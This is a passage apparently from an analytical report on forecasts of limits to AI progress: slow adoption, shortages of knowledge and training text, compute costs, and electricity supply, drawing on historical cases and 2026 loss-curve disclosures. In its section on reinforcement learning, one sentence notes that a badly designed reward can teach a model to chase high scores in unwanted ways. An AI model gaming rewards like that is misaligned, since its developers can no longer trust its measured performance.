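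These limits have caused only short delays so far. The September pause lasted eleven days, and customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new flagship model. Such a delay would hardly affect a forecast that a certain ability would exist by the end of 2026. The delays would grow if models kept failing the tests, since OpenAI would then have to solve an alignment problem, and nobody knows how long that would take. A company that holds a model back from the public can also keep using it internally, so its research may slow down much less than its releases.

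### How fast people are adopting AI

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI is a "normal technology" rests on slow adoption. They argue that people adopt AI most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, because regulators and professionals want evidence that a system is safe in each new setting. Better models still need this evidence, just as Waymo still had to drive millions of miles as its cars improved.

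User numbers seem to contradict them. In *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023. Electric motors spread far more slowly than this.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the number of people using generative AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI. Because most users used it only occasionally, it assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Firms have also been slower than individuals to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau found that fewer than 4 per cent of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 per cent two years later.

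In David's terms, asking a chatbot to draft an email is like replacing the steam engine with an electric motor but keeping the shafts. Anyone can do it in an afternoon, and it saves a little time. Redesigning a hospital or an insurance company around AI would be more like building a new factory. This would explain how AI can have more than a billion users before it has much effect on productivity.

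But AI may not need as much rebuilding as electricity did. A factory owner had to pay for a new building, whereas a company can often change its software overnight, and AI can do some of the reorganizing. Programming has changed much faster than one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's precedents, with the rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot software as examples. Programmers can test the result quickly, and few need a regulator's approval. Adoption in 2026 therefore looks very uneven, and an average across the whole economy hides the differences between industries.

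The forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy is still open. The share of working hours in which people use AI would test the forecast better than the number of users, especially in hospitals, courts and other places with strict rules. If that share rose within a few years to the level that electric motors took two decades to reach in factories, the comparison with electric motors would have failed, even if regulators still kept AI out of some jobs.

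## Knowledge and data as limits on AI

Slow adoption limits what people do with AI that already works. Other sceptics have argued that AI itself would stop improving because it had too little to learn from. In the 1960s and 1970s, they said nobody could supply a machine with enough knowledge of the world, and since 2022 many have said AI companies will run out of text to train on.

### The box and the pen

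In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that this small experiment raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, thought computers might be translating important kinds of text within five years, perhaps three.

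The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation at MIT but came to think the goal was hopeless. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) based the argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. People pick the enclosure at once because they know that a toy box fits in a playpen and not in a fountain pen, but no dictionary or grammar contains that fact. Nearby words don't reliably settle the meaning either. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" would correctly choose the writing instrument in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen", where it is wrong.

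Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, expected that a program could determine any word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who also use what they already know. When colleagues suggested giving the machine that knowledge, he said it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a computer do the same.

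He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, but argued that as long as some did, a human editor would have to check the output. He also warned that partial success didn't mean a program was nearly finished. For example, a program might reduce tens of thousands of possible translations of a sentence to 81, with three options left for each of four words (3⁴ = 81). He expected resolving the remaining ambiguity to take many times the effort already spent.

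The American agencies funding machine translation research asked the National Academy of Sciences to review it. The academy's committee, ALPAC, reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation, and saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. It also found no shortage of human translators. Oettinger, who later sat on the committee, had already agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger 1963). Most American funding for the research disappeared after the report.

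Machine translation stayed in use for tasks that needed little knowledge of the world. From 1977 a Canadian system translated weather bulletins, and the European Commission used another for rough drafts. In the late 1980s IBM researchers dropped handwritten rules and worked out likely translations from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament. Google's free service, launched in 2006, used the same general approach until it moved to neural networks in 2016.

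Sentences like Bar-Hillel's remained hard even then. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of such sentences. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program has to work out what "it" refers to. For years programs did little better than guessing, but by 2019 language models were getting about 90 per cent right, close to the human score. They had trained on a large part of the web, without anyone writing the universal encyclopedia for them. People on the web mention boxes, pens and playpens often enough for a model to pick up which fits inside which. Weaver's method of looking at the surrounding words then worked, because the program applying it had something like a reader's background knowledge. The solution was also statistical, although *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) has a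 section criticizing the "overestimation of statistics".

Dostert's five years ended in 1959, so if good general translation arrived around 2020, it came about sixty years late, and the verdict on Bar-Hillel's argument is "delayed". Missing knowledge was probably the main cause, but it is hard to separate from missing computing power, since no computer of 1960 could have stored the necessary text or learned from it. The loss of American funding also added some years to the delay, though well-funded projects in Japan and Europe in the 1980s didn't solve the problem either. Bar-Hillel was right about the foreseeable future, but he was wrong to say that no "imaginable" program could ever choose the right meaning of "pen".

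### Rules taken from experts

Expert systems met the same obstacle in narrower fields. These programs, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, applied rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms and this test result, suspect this bacterium". Programmers spent months interviewing specialists to get the rules, but the specialists often could not explain how they reached a judgment. In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who helped invent expert systems, identified this step as the bottleneck in building them. People soon called it the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

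Keeping a system up to date also took a lot of work. Digital Equipment used a system called XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer needed. XCON grew from fewer than 1,000 rules in 1980 to more than 10,000 by the end of the decade, and staff had to revise a large share of them every year as the products changed. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project tried to write down common sense. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 350 person-years. It eventually took more than 1,000, and the project's roughly 25 million facts and rules still did not give Cyc general common sense.

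Feigenbaum saw the bottleneck as a problem to work on, not a reason to give up, so the forecast scored here is that of Japan's Fifth Generation project. The project began in 1982 with a ten-year plan to build computers that would hold large stores of expert knowledge, converse in ordinary language and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. It ended in 1992 without producing them. Chatbots that could answer questions across most professions appeared in 2022 and 2023, so the verdict is again "delayed", by about thirty years.

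AI systems with enough knowledge could still face other obstacles. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists rated the treatment advice of MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on infections, at least as highly as that of Stanford's medical faculty. But hospitals never used it, partly because doctors had to type in every answer and nobody knew who would be liable for a mistake.

Learning from text removed the need to interview experts. In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a passage. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more likely. A model that has learned which drugs treat which infections will predict the words of a medical textbook better than one that has not, so the adjustments tend to build in such facts. Doctors had been publishing this knowledge for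 centuries, but in a form that rule-based programs could not use. Learning from text got around the bottleneck, but too late for the bottleneck to count as "bypassed".

### How much text there is

A method that learns from text needs a great deal of it. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated how much suitable text exists and when developers would have used it all. They put the indexed web at roughly 500 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, each about four-fifths of an English word. After removing pages too poor to be worth training on and allowing for the fact that a model can learn from the same text several times, they estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

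They forecast demand in two ways and combined the results. One extended the past growth of training sets. The other started from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. For a given amount of compute, the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would therefore have 15 trillion parameters and need about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch's own estimate was 5 × 10²⁸, a level it expected developers to reach in 2028. Under this rule, a hundredfold increase in compute needs only ten times as much text.

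Developers often use more text than the rule suggests, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter. The stock of text would run out by 2027 if developers exceeded the rule by a factor of five, and by 2025 if they exceeded it by a factor of 100.

The group had made an earlier forecast in 2022, when it wrote that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026.

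| | 2022 forecast | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as usable | A roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated sources such as books and papers | Carefully filtered public text, reused several times |
| Estimated stock | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens |
| Fully used by | 2024 as the central estimate | 2026 to 2032, with 80 per cent confidence |

Two findings from 2023 raised the estimate. Carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated collections, which made the stock about five times larger. Models can also train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, which multiplied the stock by another two to five. Multiplying the original 10 trillion by these factors gives 100 to 250 trillion, close to the new figure. But a stock thirty times larger moved the central date by only about four years, to 2028, because fast-growing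 demand soon uses up even a large addition. For the same reason, Hubbert's extra oil fields had little effect on the date of his peak.

An argument from the 2022 figures that AI would stall in 2024 is rated "never bound". Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on more text than the estimated total stock of good text, and the developers of other models kept enlarging their training sets.

Villalobos and his colleagues did not predict a stall themselves. They expected that scarcity would lead companies to invest in new methods, and that some of these would succeed. In the meantime developers could enlarge the model while keeping the text fixed. A formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 shows why this would eventually stop helping:

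loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from experiments. Increasing *N* shrinks the second term but does not change the third. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that larger models could make up for as much as a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off. They thought progress beyond 2030 would need something new.

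### The disappointments of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and gave a shrinking supply of good text as one reason. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. A month later Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told a conference in Vancouver that pretraining "as we know it" would end. Computing power was growing, he said, but "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached "peak data".

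Like Crookes, Sutskever suggested substitutes. He mentioned agents, data generated by AI models, and letting a model do more computation before it answers. He was arguing that one way of training models faced a bottleneck, but many people took his remarks as a forecast that AI progress would slow.

That December, Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor responded in *Is AI progress slowing down?* They thought it was premature to declare the end of larger models, and pointed out that industry leaders had been just as confident in the opposite view shortly before. They expected extra computation at the time of answering to help most in mathematics and programming, where problems have clear correct answers. They were more doubtful about tasks such as translation, arguing that a model can't use reasoning to work out a language's idioms if it has never encountered them. Bar-Hillel had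 made a similar argument about the playpen.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, widely reported to be Orion, in February 2025. It was expensive to run and only modestly better than its predecessor at most tasks, and OpenAI already had a cheaper way to improve its models. Figures published in 2026 show that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o, so the additional pretraining had some effect.

### Making and buying more data

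Reinforcement learning offered a cheaper way to improve models by rewarding successful attempts at a task. For example, a model might try a mathematics problem many times while a program checks each answer, and training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model's own attempts supply most of the new data. OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 showed how much this could improve an existing model.

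Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. After the first of these "reasoning models" appeared, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change of pace to April 2024, five months before o1 came out. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems may therefore not fully explain the speed-up, although a date fitted to so few models could easily be off by several months. In either case, measured progress sped up in the years when the shortage of text was supposed to slow it down.

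This method needs tasks with reliable checks, and those take work to build. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's research, the company runs thousands of training environments. A badly designed reward in even one environment can teach a model to seek high scores in unwanted ways. The supply of good tasks could become the next bottleneck, much as Carr would expect after engineers clear a reverse salient.

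Companies also found ways to get more out of ordinary text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as using fresh text, and that further repetition adds less and less. Rewriting the text works better than repeating it. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot compared training ten times on the same passages with training once on ten AI-written versions of them. On a test of factual questions, the model trained on the rewritten versions got about 29 per cent right, compared with about 24 per cent for the model trained on the repeated passages.

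Some researchers warned that training on AI-generated text would ruin models. A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that if each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare facts disappear and the text eventually turns into nonsense. In later experiments, the decline largely stopped when researchers kept the human text and added the synthetic text to it, which is closer to what companies do.

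Better selection of text has also mattered. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) took a public model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach the same results by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44. The largest test model was trained with 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than a leading commercial model, and the tests were easy, so the ratio between the two gains may differ at full size. Still, a fixed amount of web text became much more useful over those six years, and a simple count of tokens does not measure that improvement.

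Developers paid for data too. OpenAI signed a deal with News Corp in 2024, reportedly worth $250 million over five years. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books, and in 2025 agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. Several firms now hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write problems and grade answers, and one of them, Surge AI, reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024.

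These payments suggest that good data was scarce. In 2024 AI companies spent far more on computing than on data, and Villalobos and his colleagues expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. By that test, data was not the main limit in 2025, when known spending on data came to a few billion dollars, a small fraction of what the largest technology companies spent on buildings and equipment.

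### What the loss curves show

Until November 2026 outsiders had to judge the state of pretraining from finished products. That month OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the same figures for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). They were discussing whether companies should agree to cap this kind of progress until they understand their models better, but the figures also bear on the claim that data is running out.

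To measure loss, researchers give a model text that it did not train on and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 50 per cent after the first three words, that token adds 0.69 to the sum used to calculate the loss. At 10 per cent, it adds 2.30. A lower loss therefore means better prediction. Perplexity expresses the same measure as *e* raised to the power of the loss.

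OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase. The loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40 to 47 per cent. Most of the improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

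The table gives some of the figures reported by 机器之心 and each model's score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own text and units, so an OpenAI loss can't be compared with an Anthropic one.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
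| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The loss curves for Claude and OpenAI's models are not flattening now, but both were flat around the time of the 2024 reports that pretraining had slowed, so those reports described something real. Claude's loss did not change between June 2024 and February 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI's hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Over the same period capability scores kept rising, mostly because of reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure.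 A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

A flat stretch in loss does not show that text had run out, because two models with identical losses may share the same pretraining, with the company improving only the later stages. For OpenAI, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall in loss in 2026 is partly a catch-up and may not last.

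Anthropic's curve is smoother. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year from March 2023 to February 2025, and then by about 0.024 a year until November 2026 for released models, or 0.031 if the latest internal model is included. The curve has become steeper, but by much less than OpenAI's.

The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI's sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of its curve may be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss without any change in ability. Lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity favours a more confident model only if its accuracy has risen to match, so a model that is slightly more accurate but much more confident can score worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point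 out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity.

The curves must flatten eventually, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The constant *E* in DeepMind's formula represents this unpredictability, and nobody knows its value for the text that these companies use. If the curves level off, models could therefore be close to the best possible prediction rather than short of data.

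### What companies do not publish about their data

Neither company's loss figures show how much text it used. Loss could fall because of more text, better text, a larger model or algorithmic progress (methods that need less computing). Raschka would like OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute instead of dates, which would separate at least some of these causes.

In its documentation for the gpt-oss models, OpenAI says only that it trained them on "trillions" of tokens of text. The leading American companies generally do not disclose how many distinct tokens they use, how often they repeat them, or what share AI models generated. Chinese developers have published more. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of Epoch's estimated stock of text, though some of those tokens were synthetic.

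The argument that a shortage of text would stall AI by 2026 was wrong, since capability scores rose faster after 2024 than before. Whether the shortage counts as "bypassed" or "never bound" depends on how close AI companies came to using all the useful text, which only they know. Their large payments for books, articles and expert work make "bypassed" more likely. Epoch's revised forecast is "open" until 2032. Companies keep their token counts secret, so one could use up the public stock of text without outsiders noticing.

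## Computing power, money and electricity as limits on AI

Computing power looked like the main obstacle to AI as early as 1973, when the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill blamed much of its disappointing progress on a "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must consider multiplies with every step, so methods that solve toy problems fail on real ones. Britain then cut most of its support for AI research.

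A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks ten moves ahead, counting both sides, faces 35¹⁰ sequences, or nearly 3 quadrillion. At 1,000 a second, checking them all would take almost 90,000 years. Programmers already knew a shortcut that skips moves a sensible opponent would never allow, and at best it cuts the time to a little over a day. Even with the shortcut, each further move takes about six times as much work. If computers double in speed every two years, the program can look one move further ahead about every five years.

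In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet John McCarthy and other AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet, then lost to a computer in 1989. This report therefore classes the researchers' forecast as "delayed", by eleven years, mainly because of the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described in 1973. Go has about 250 moves per turn, and no computer beat a top player until 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo did so by using neural networks to pick out the few moves worth examining.

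Neural networks had been short of computing power too. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that Frank Rosenblatt, who built the first ones, warned in 1960 that adding connections would soon overload an ordinary computer. Hardware improved roughly 50,000-fold in the following decades, but in 2009 researchers still found large networks too slow. They then moved the networks to graphics chips, which by 2012 ran them more than 35 times as fast.

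### Forecasts that computing growth would slow

After 2012, AI developers' use of computing power grew so fast that several analysts thought the growth could not last. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that training compute for the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase. Two months later, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) argued that the trend would become unaffordable within three and a half to ten years.

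Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated that if the same trend continued, a single training run would cost more than the yearly output of the US economy by June 2026. In 2025 Epoch AI gave a different reason to expect a slowdown: larger computing projects take longer to build.

| Forecast | Trend assumed | Limit named | Date given | Record so far | Verdict |
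|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | Largest run doubles every 3.5 months | Cost | Between early 2022 and mid-2028 | The trend broke in 2018, and doubling has since taken about six months | Held |
| Thompson and colleagues | Small gains in accuracy need far more computing | Cost, hardware and carbon emissions | "Soon" | Largest run grew more than 1,000-fold in five years, and methods improved | Bypassed |
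| Lohn and Musser | Largest run doubles every 3.4 months | Cost, chip supply and traffic between processors | Slowdown perhaps under way by 2022 | Same as for Carey | Held |
| Epoch AI | A leading company's computing stock grows 2.2-fold a year | Construction times and cautious investors | Trillion-dollar cluster slips from about 2030 to 2035 | No clear slowdown yet | Open |

Carey was right that the trend could not continue. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 until mid-2025, the largest training run would have cost about $20 trillion at 2025 chip rental prices. But cost does not explain why the trend ended when it did. The post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. GPT-3, the best-known large model of that period, cost only about $5 million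 to $12 million to train, and several companies could have paid ten times as much.

A likelier explanation is that researchers had used up some easy gains. In 2012 they trained a leading image model, AlexNet, on two graphics chips for less than a week. By 2019 they were training one on about 1,000 specialized chips at once. They could not repeat that increase without building much larger machines.

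Growth then resumed at a slower pace, as the sceptics had predicted, but it was still about fourfold a year. By outside estimates, the computing power used in the largest training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. That is a doubling about every six months, the same rate that *Projecting compute trends in machine learning* gives for the deep-learning era as a whole.

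The advice in the CSET report has held up less well than the forecast. CSET expected researchers to turn partly from "more compute" to better methods and specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It therefore urged governments to invest in talented researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power". Researchers did find better methods, but the leading companies also kept outspending their rivals.

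A later CSET paper, *Scaling AI*, estimated that a billion-dollar version of one model would pass only about 80 per cent of a benchmark, and a trillion-dollar version 90 per cent. Users had already exceeded both figures by using existing models more inventively.

### Why the accuracy forecast failed

Thompson and colleagues had a more detailed argument. They collected 1,058 research papers and estimated how much computing it took to reduce errors in five tasks, such as recognizing images and translating. For ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, one of their estimates was that

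computing needed ∝ (1 / error rate)¹⁴

The best error rate at the time was 11.5 per cent. Reducing it to 5 per cent means dividing it by 2.3, which would multiply the computing required by 2.3¹⁴, or about 100,000, and raise the cost of training from $1 million to $100 billion. In theory, the exponent could be as low as 4, which would require only 28 times as much computing. That gap suggested plenty of room for better methods, and the paper called for them.

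Nobody is known to have reached 5 per cent error on ImageNet, so the narrow forecast has held. This may be partly because roughly 5 per cent of the test's images are mislabelled. The translation target was an even worse measure of progress, because the score depends on how closely a translation matches a reference text, and two good translators can choose different words. Language models became much better translators without coming near that target. The verdict of "bypassed" applies to the paper's broader claim that the cost of computing would soon hold back deep learning in general.

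### One cost extrapolation step by step

These forecasts all depend on extending an exponential trend to a sum that nobody could pay. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* provides enough figures to follow the calculation:

1. The starting point is Minerva, a Google model from 2022, which cost an estimated $3.27 million in computing for its final training run.
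2. The ceiling is $233 billion, or 1 per cent of US output in 2021.
3. The ceiling is about 71,000 times the starting cost, and 71,000 is 10 multiplied by itself 4.85 times.
4. Costs had been growing by 0.49 of a factor of ten each year, or about threefold.
5. Dividing 4.85 by 0.49 gives 9.9 years, so costs would reach the ceiling in 2032.

The date when costs reach the ceiling depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting cost. If Minerva had cost ten times as much, the date would be only two years earlier. At OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling, costs would reach the ceiling in early 2027. A later estimate, that the cost of training the most expensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, gives about 2035. Carey, Lohn and Musser's dates were so early because they used the fastest of these growth rates.

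The calculation shows when spending on a single training run would have to stop growing faster than the economy, but it does not show that AI progress would stop at that point.

### Computing growth and capability growth

Better methods can make up for some of a shortfall in computing, so a forecast that computing growth will slow is not enough to show that AI will improve more slowly. That conclusion needs its own evidence, though it is often drawn from the computing forecast alone.

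Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much better methods have contributed. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much a model gains from more computing, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Comparing small and large models that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

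The best score rose by 0.55 points a year, and methods accounted for 0.30 of those points, a little more than half. On this estimate, capability would still have grown at about half its usual speed if developers had stopped increasing the computing they used. The remaining 0.25 points a year correspond to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to outside estimates of how fast companies actually increased it.

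The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The estimate is fourfold a year for one of the three families of Meta models and twentyfold for another, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The formula also assumes that a new method helps equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. If so, some of the gain attributed to better methods is due to the larger computers that made them worthwhile.

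Growth in AI capabilities sped up in 2024, as Epoch AI's capability score showed. The test that Ho and colleagues used to detect the change raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations with no speed-up. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend lines by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI was progressing fast in the skills needed for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

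### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it from prices, chip purchases and speed. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan revealed Anthropic's loss curve and disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable available when they came out. He wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high.

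A run of 10²⁶ operations is small by the standards of the current boom in data-centre construction. It would take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, if 40 per cent of the chip's capacity went to useful work. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $140 million. It would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months and draw roughly 45 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre could carry out about twenty such runs at once.

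The statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. A comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The commenter had guessed that Claude Opus 4 needed the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, and now thinks 25,000 is more likely. According to backslashN, the figure includes reinforcement learning. It may still leave out other computing. For example, a small model trained on the output of a large one benefits from computing that its own total might not include. Ho and colleagues excluded such models from their estimate for this reason.

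Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar statement the same day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the figures may not apply to OpenAI or Google.

Anthropic may still need as much computing power overall. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers run many experiments before they settle on a method, and they need still more chips to serve customers. A shortage could therefore slow progress even if no single training run came close to the limit. Whether it would slow research in particular depends on how well researchers can replace experiments with better ideas.

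### The case that electricity is the tightest limit

In 1999 Huber and Mills overestimated how much electricity computers were using, but today's warnings start from better measurements. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Berkeley Lab's estimate that data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of US electricity. It also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual building projects and found more than 80 gigawatts of new data centres that could open by 2030.

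According to CSIS, these would add about 3 per cent a year to US electricity demand. American utilities grew more than twice as fast in the 1950s and 1960s, and they built over 220 gigawatts of gas plants from 2001 to 2005. The new power needed is not extraordinary, so the bottleneck argument depends on why utilities can't build at their old pace.

One reason is that they have had little practice, because national electricity demand has hardly grown since 2007. Total generating capacity rose by 172 gigawatts after 2010, but much of the increase was wind and solar, which may produce little when demand is highest. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts 100 megawatts of solar panels as 13 megawatts of dependable supply, compared with 78 for gas and 84 for coal. Applying these percentages to the whole country, CSIS found that dependable capacity had stagnated or fallen since 2010.

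The other reason is a shortage of equipment. Builders can finish a gas plant in as little as a year, but CSIS reported in 2025 that the makers of large gas turbines had orders stretching past 2028. A plant with a turbine ordered then was unlikely to open before 2030. Transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and a data centre, were also scarce. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large one at about two and a half years in 2025. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, new sites faced waits of up to seven years for power.

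These waiting lists show unmet demand, though they probably exaggerate it, since developers often apply in several places for one project. But CSIS also reports that the largest technology companies could not get enough power for the chips they already had. Electricity was therefore the binding factor for those companies, meaning that more of it would have sped progress and more of anything else would have done little. In China, by contrast, electricity is plentiful and American export rules make chips the scarcer input.

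### How companies get around the grid

Developers who can't wait for the grid are generating their own power. When xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, it rented gas generators small enough to move by road, although their electricity costs far more than a large plant's. The energy news site Latitude Media reports that Colossus added at least 20 more gas turbines in 2025, and that residents have to breathe the pollution. The first site of Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, has a grid connection and its own new gas plant. A second Texas site is planned to run entirely off the grid, with up to 1.4 gigawatts of gas generators.

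They can afford this because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost roughly $500 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. If the building and its chips cost $40 billion and last five years, they cost $8 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by about 6 per cent, which many companies would gladly pay to open a year earlier. The limit is therefore how quickly suppliers can deliver electricity, not its price.

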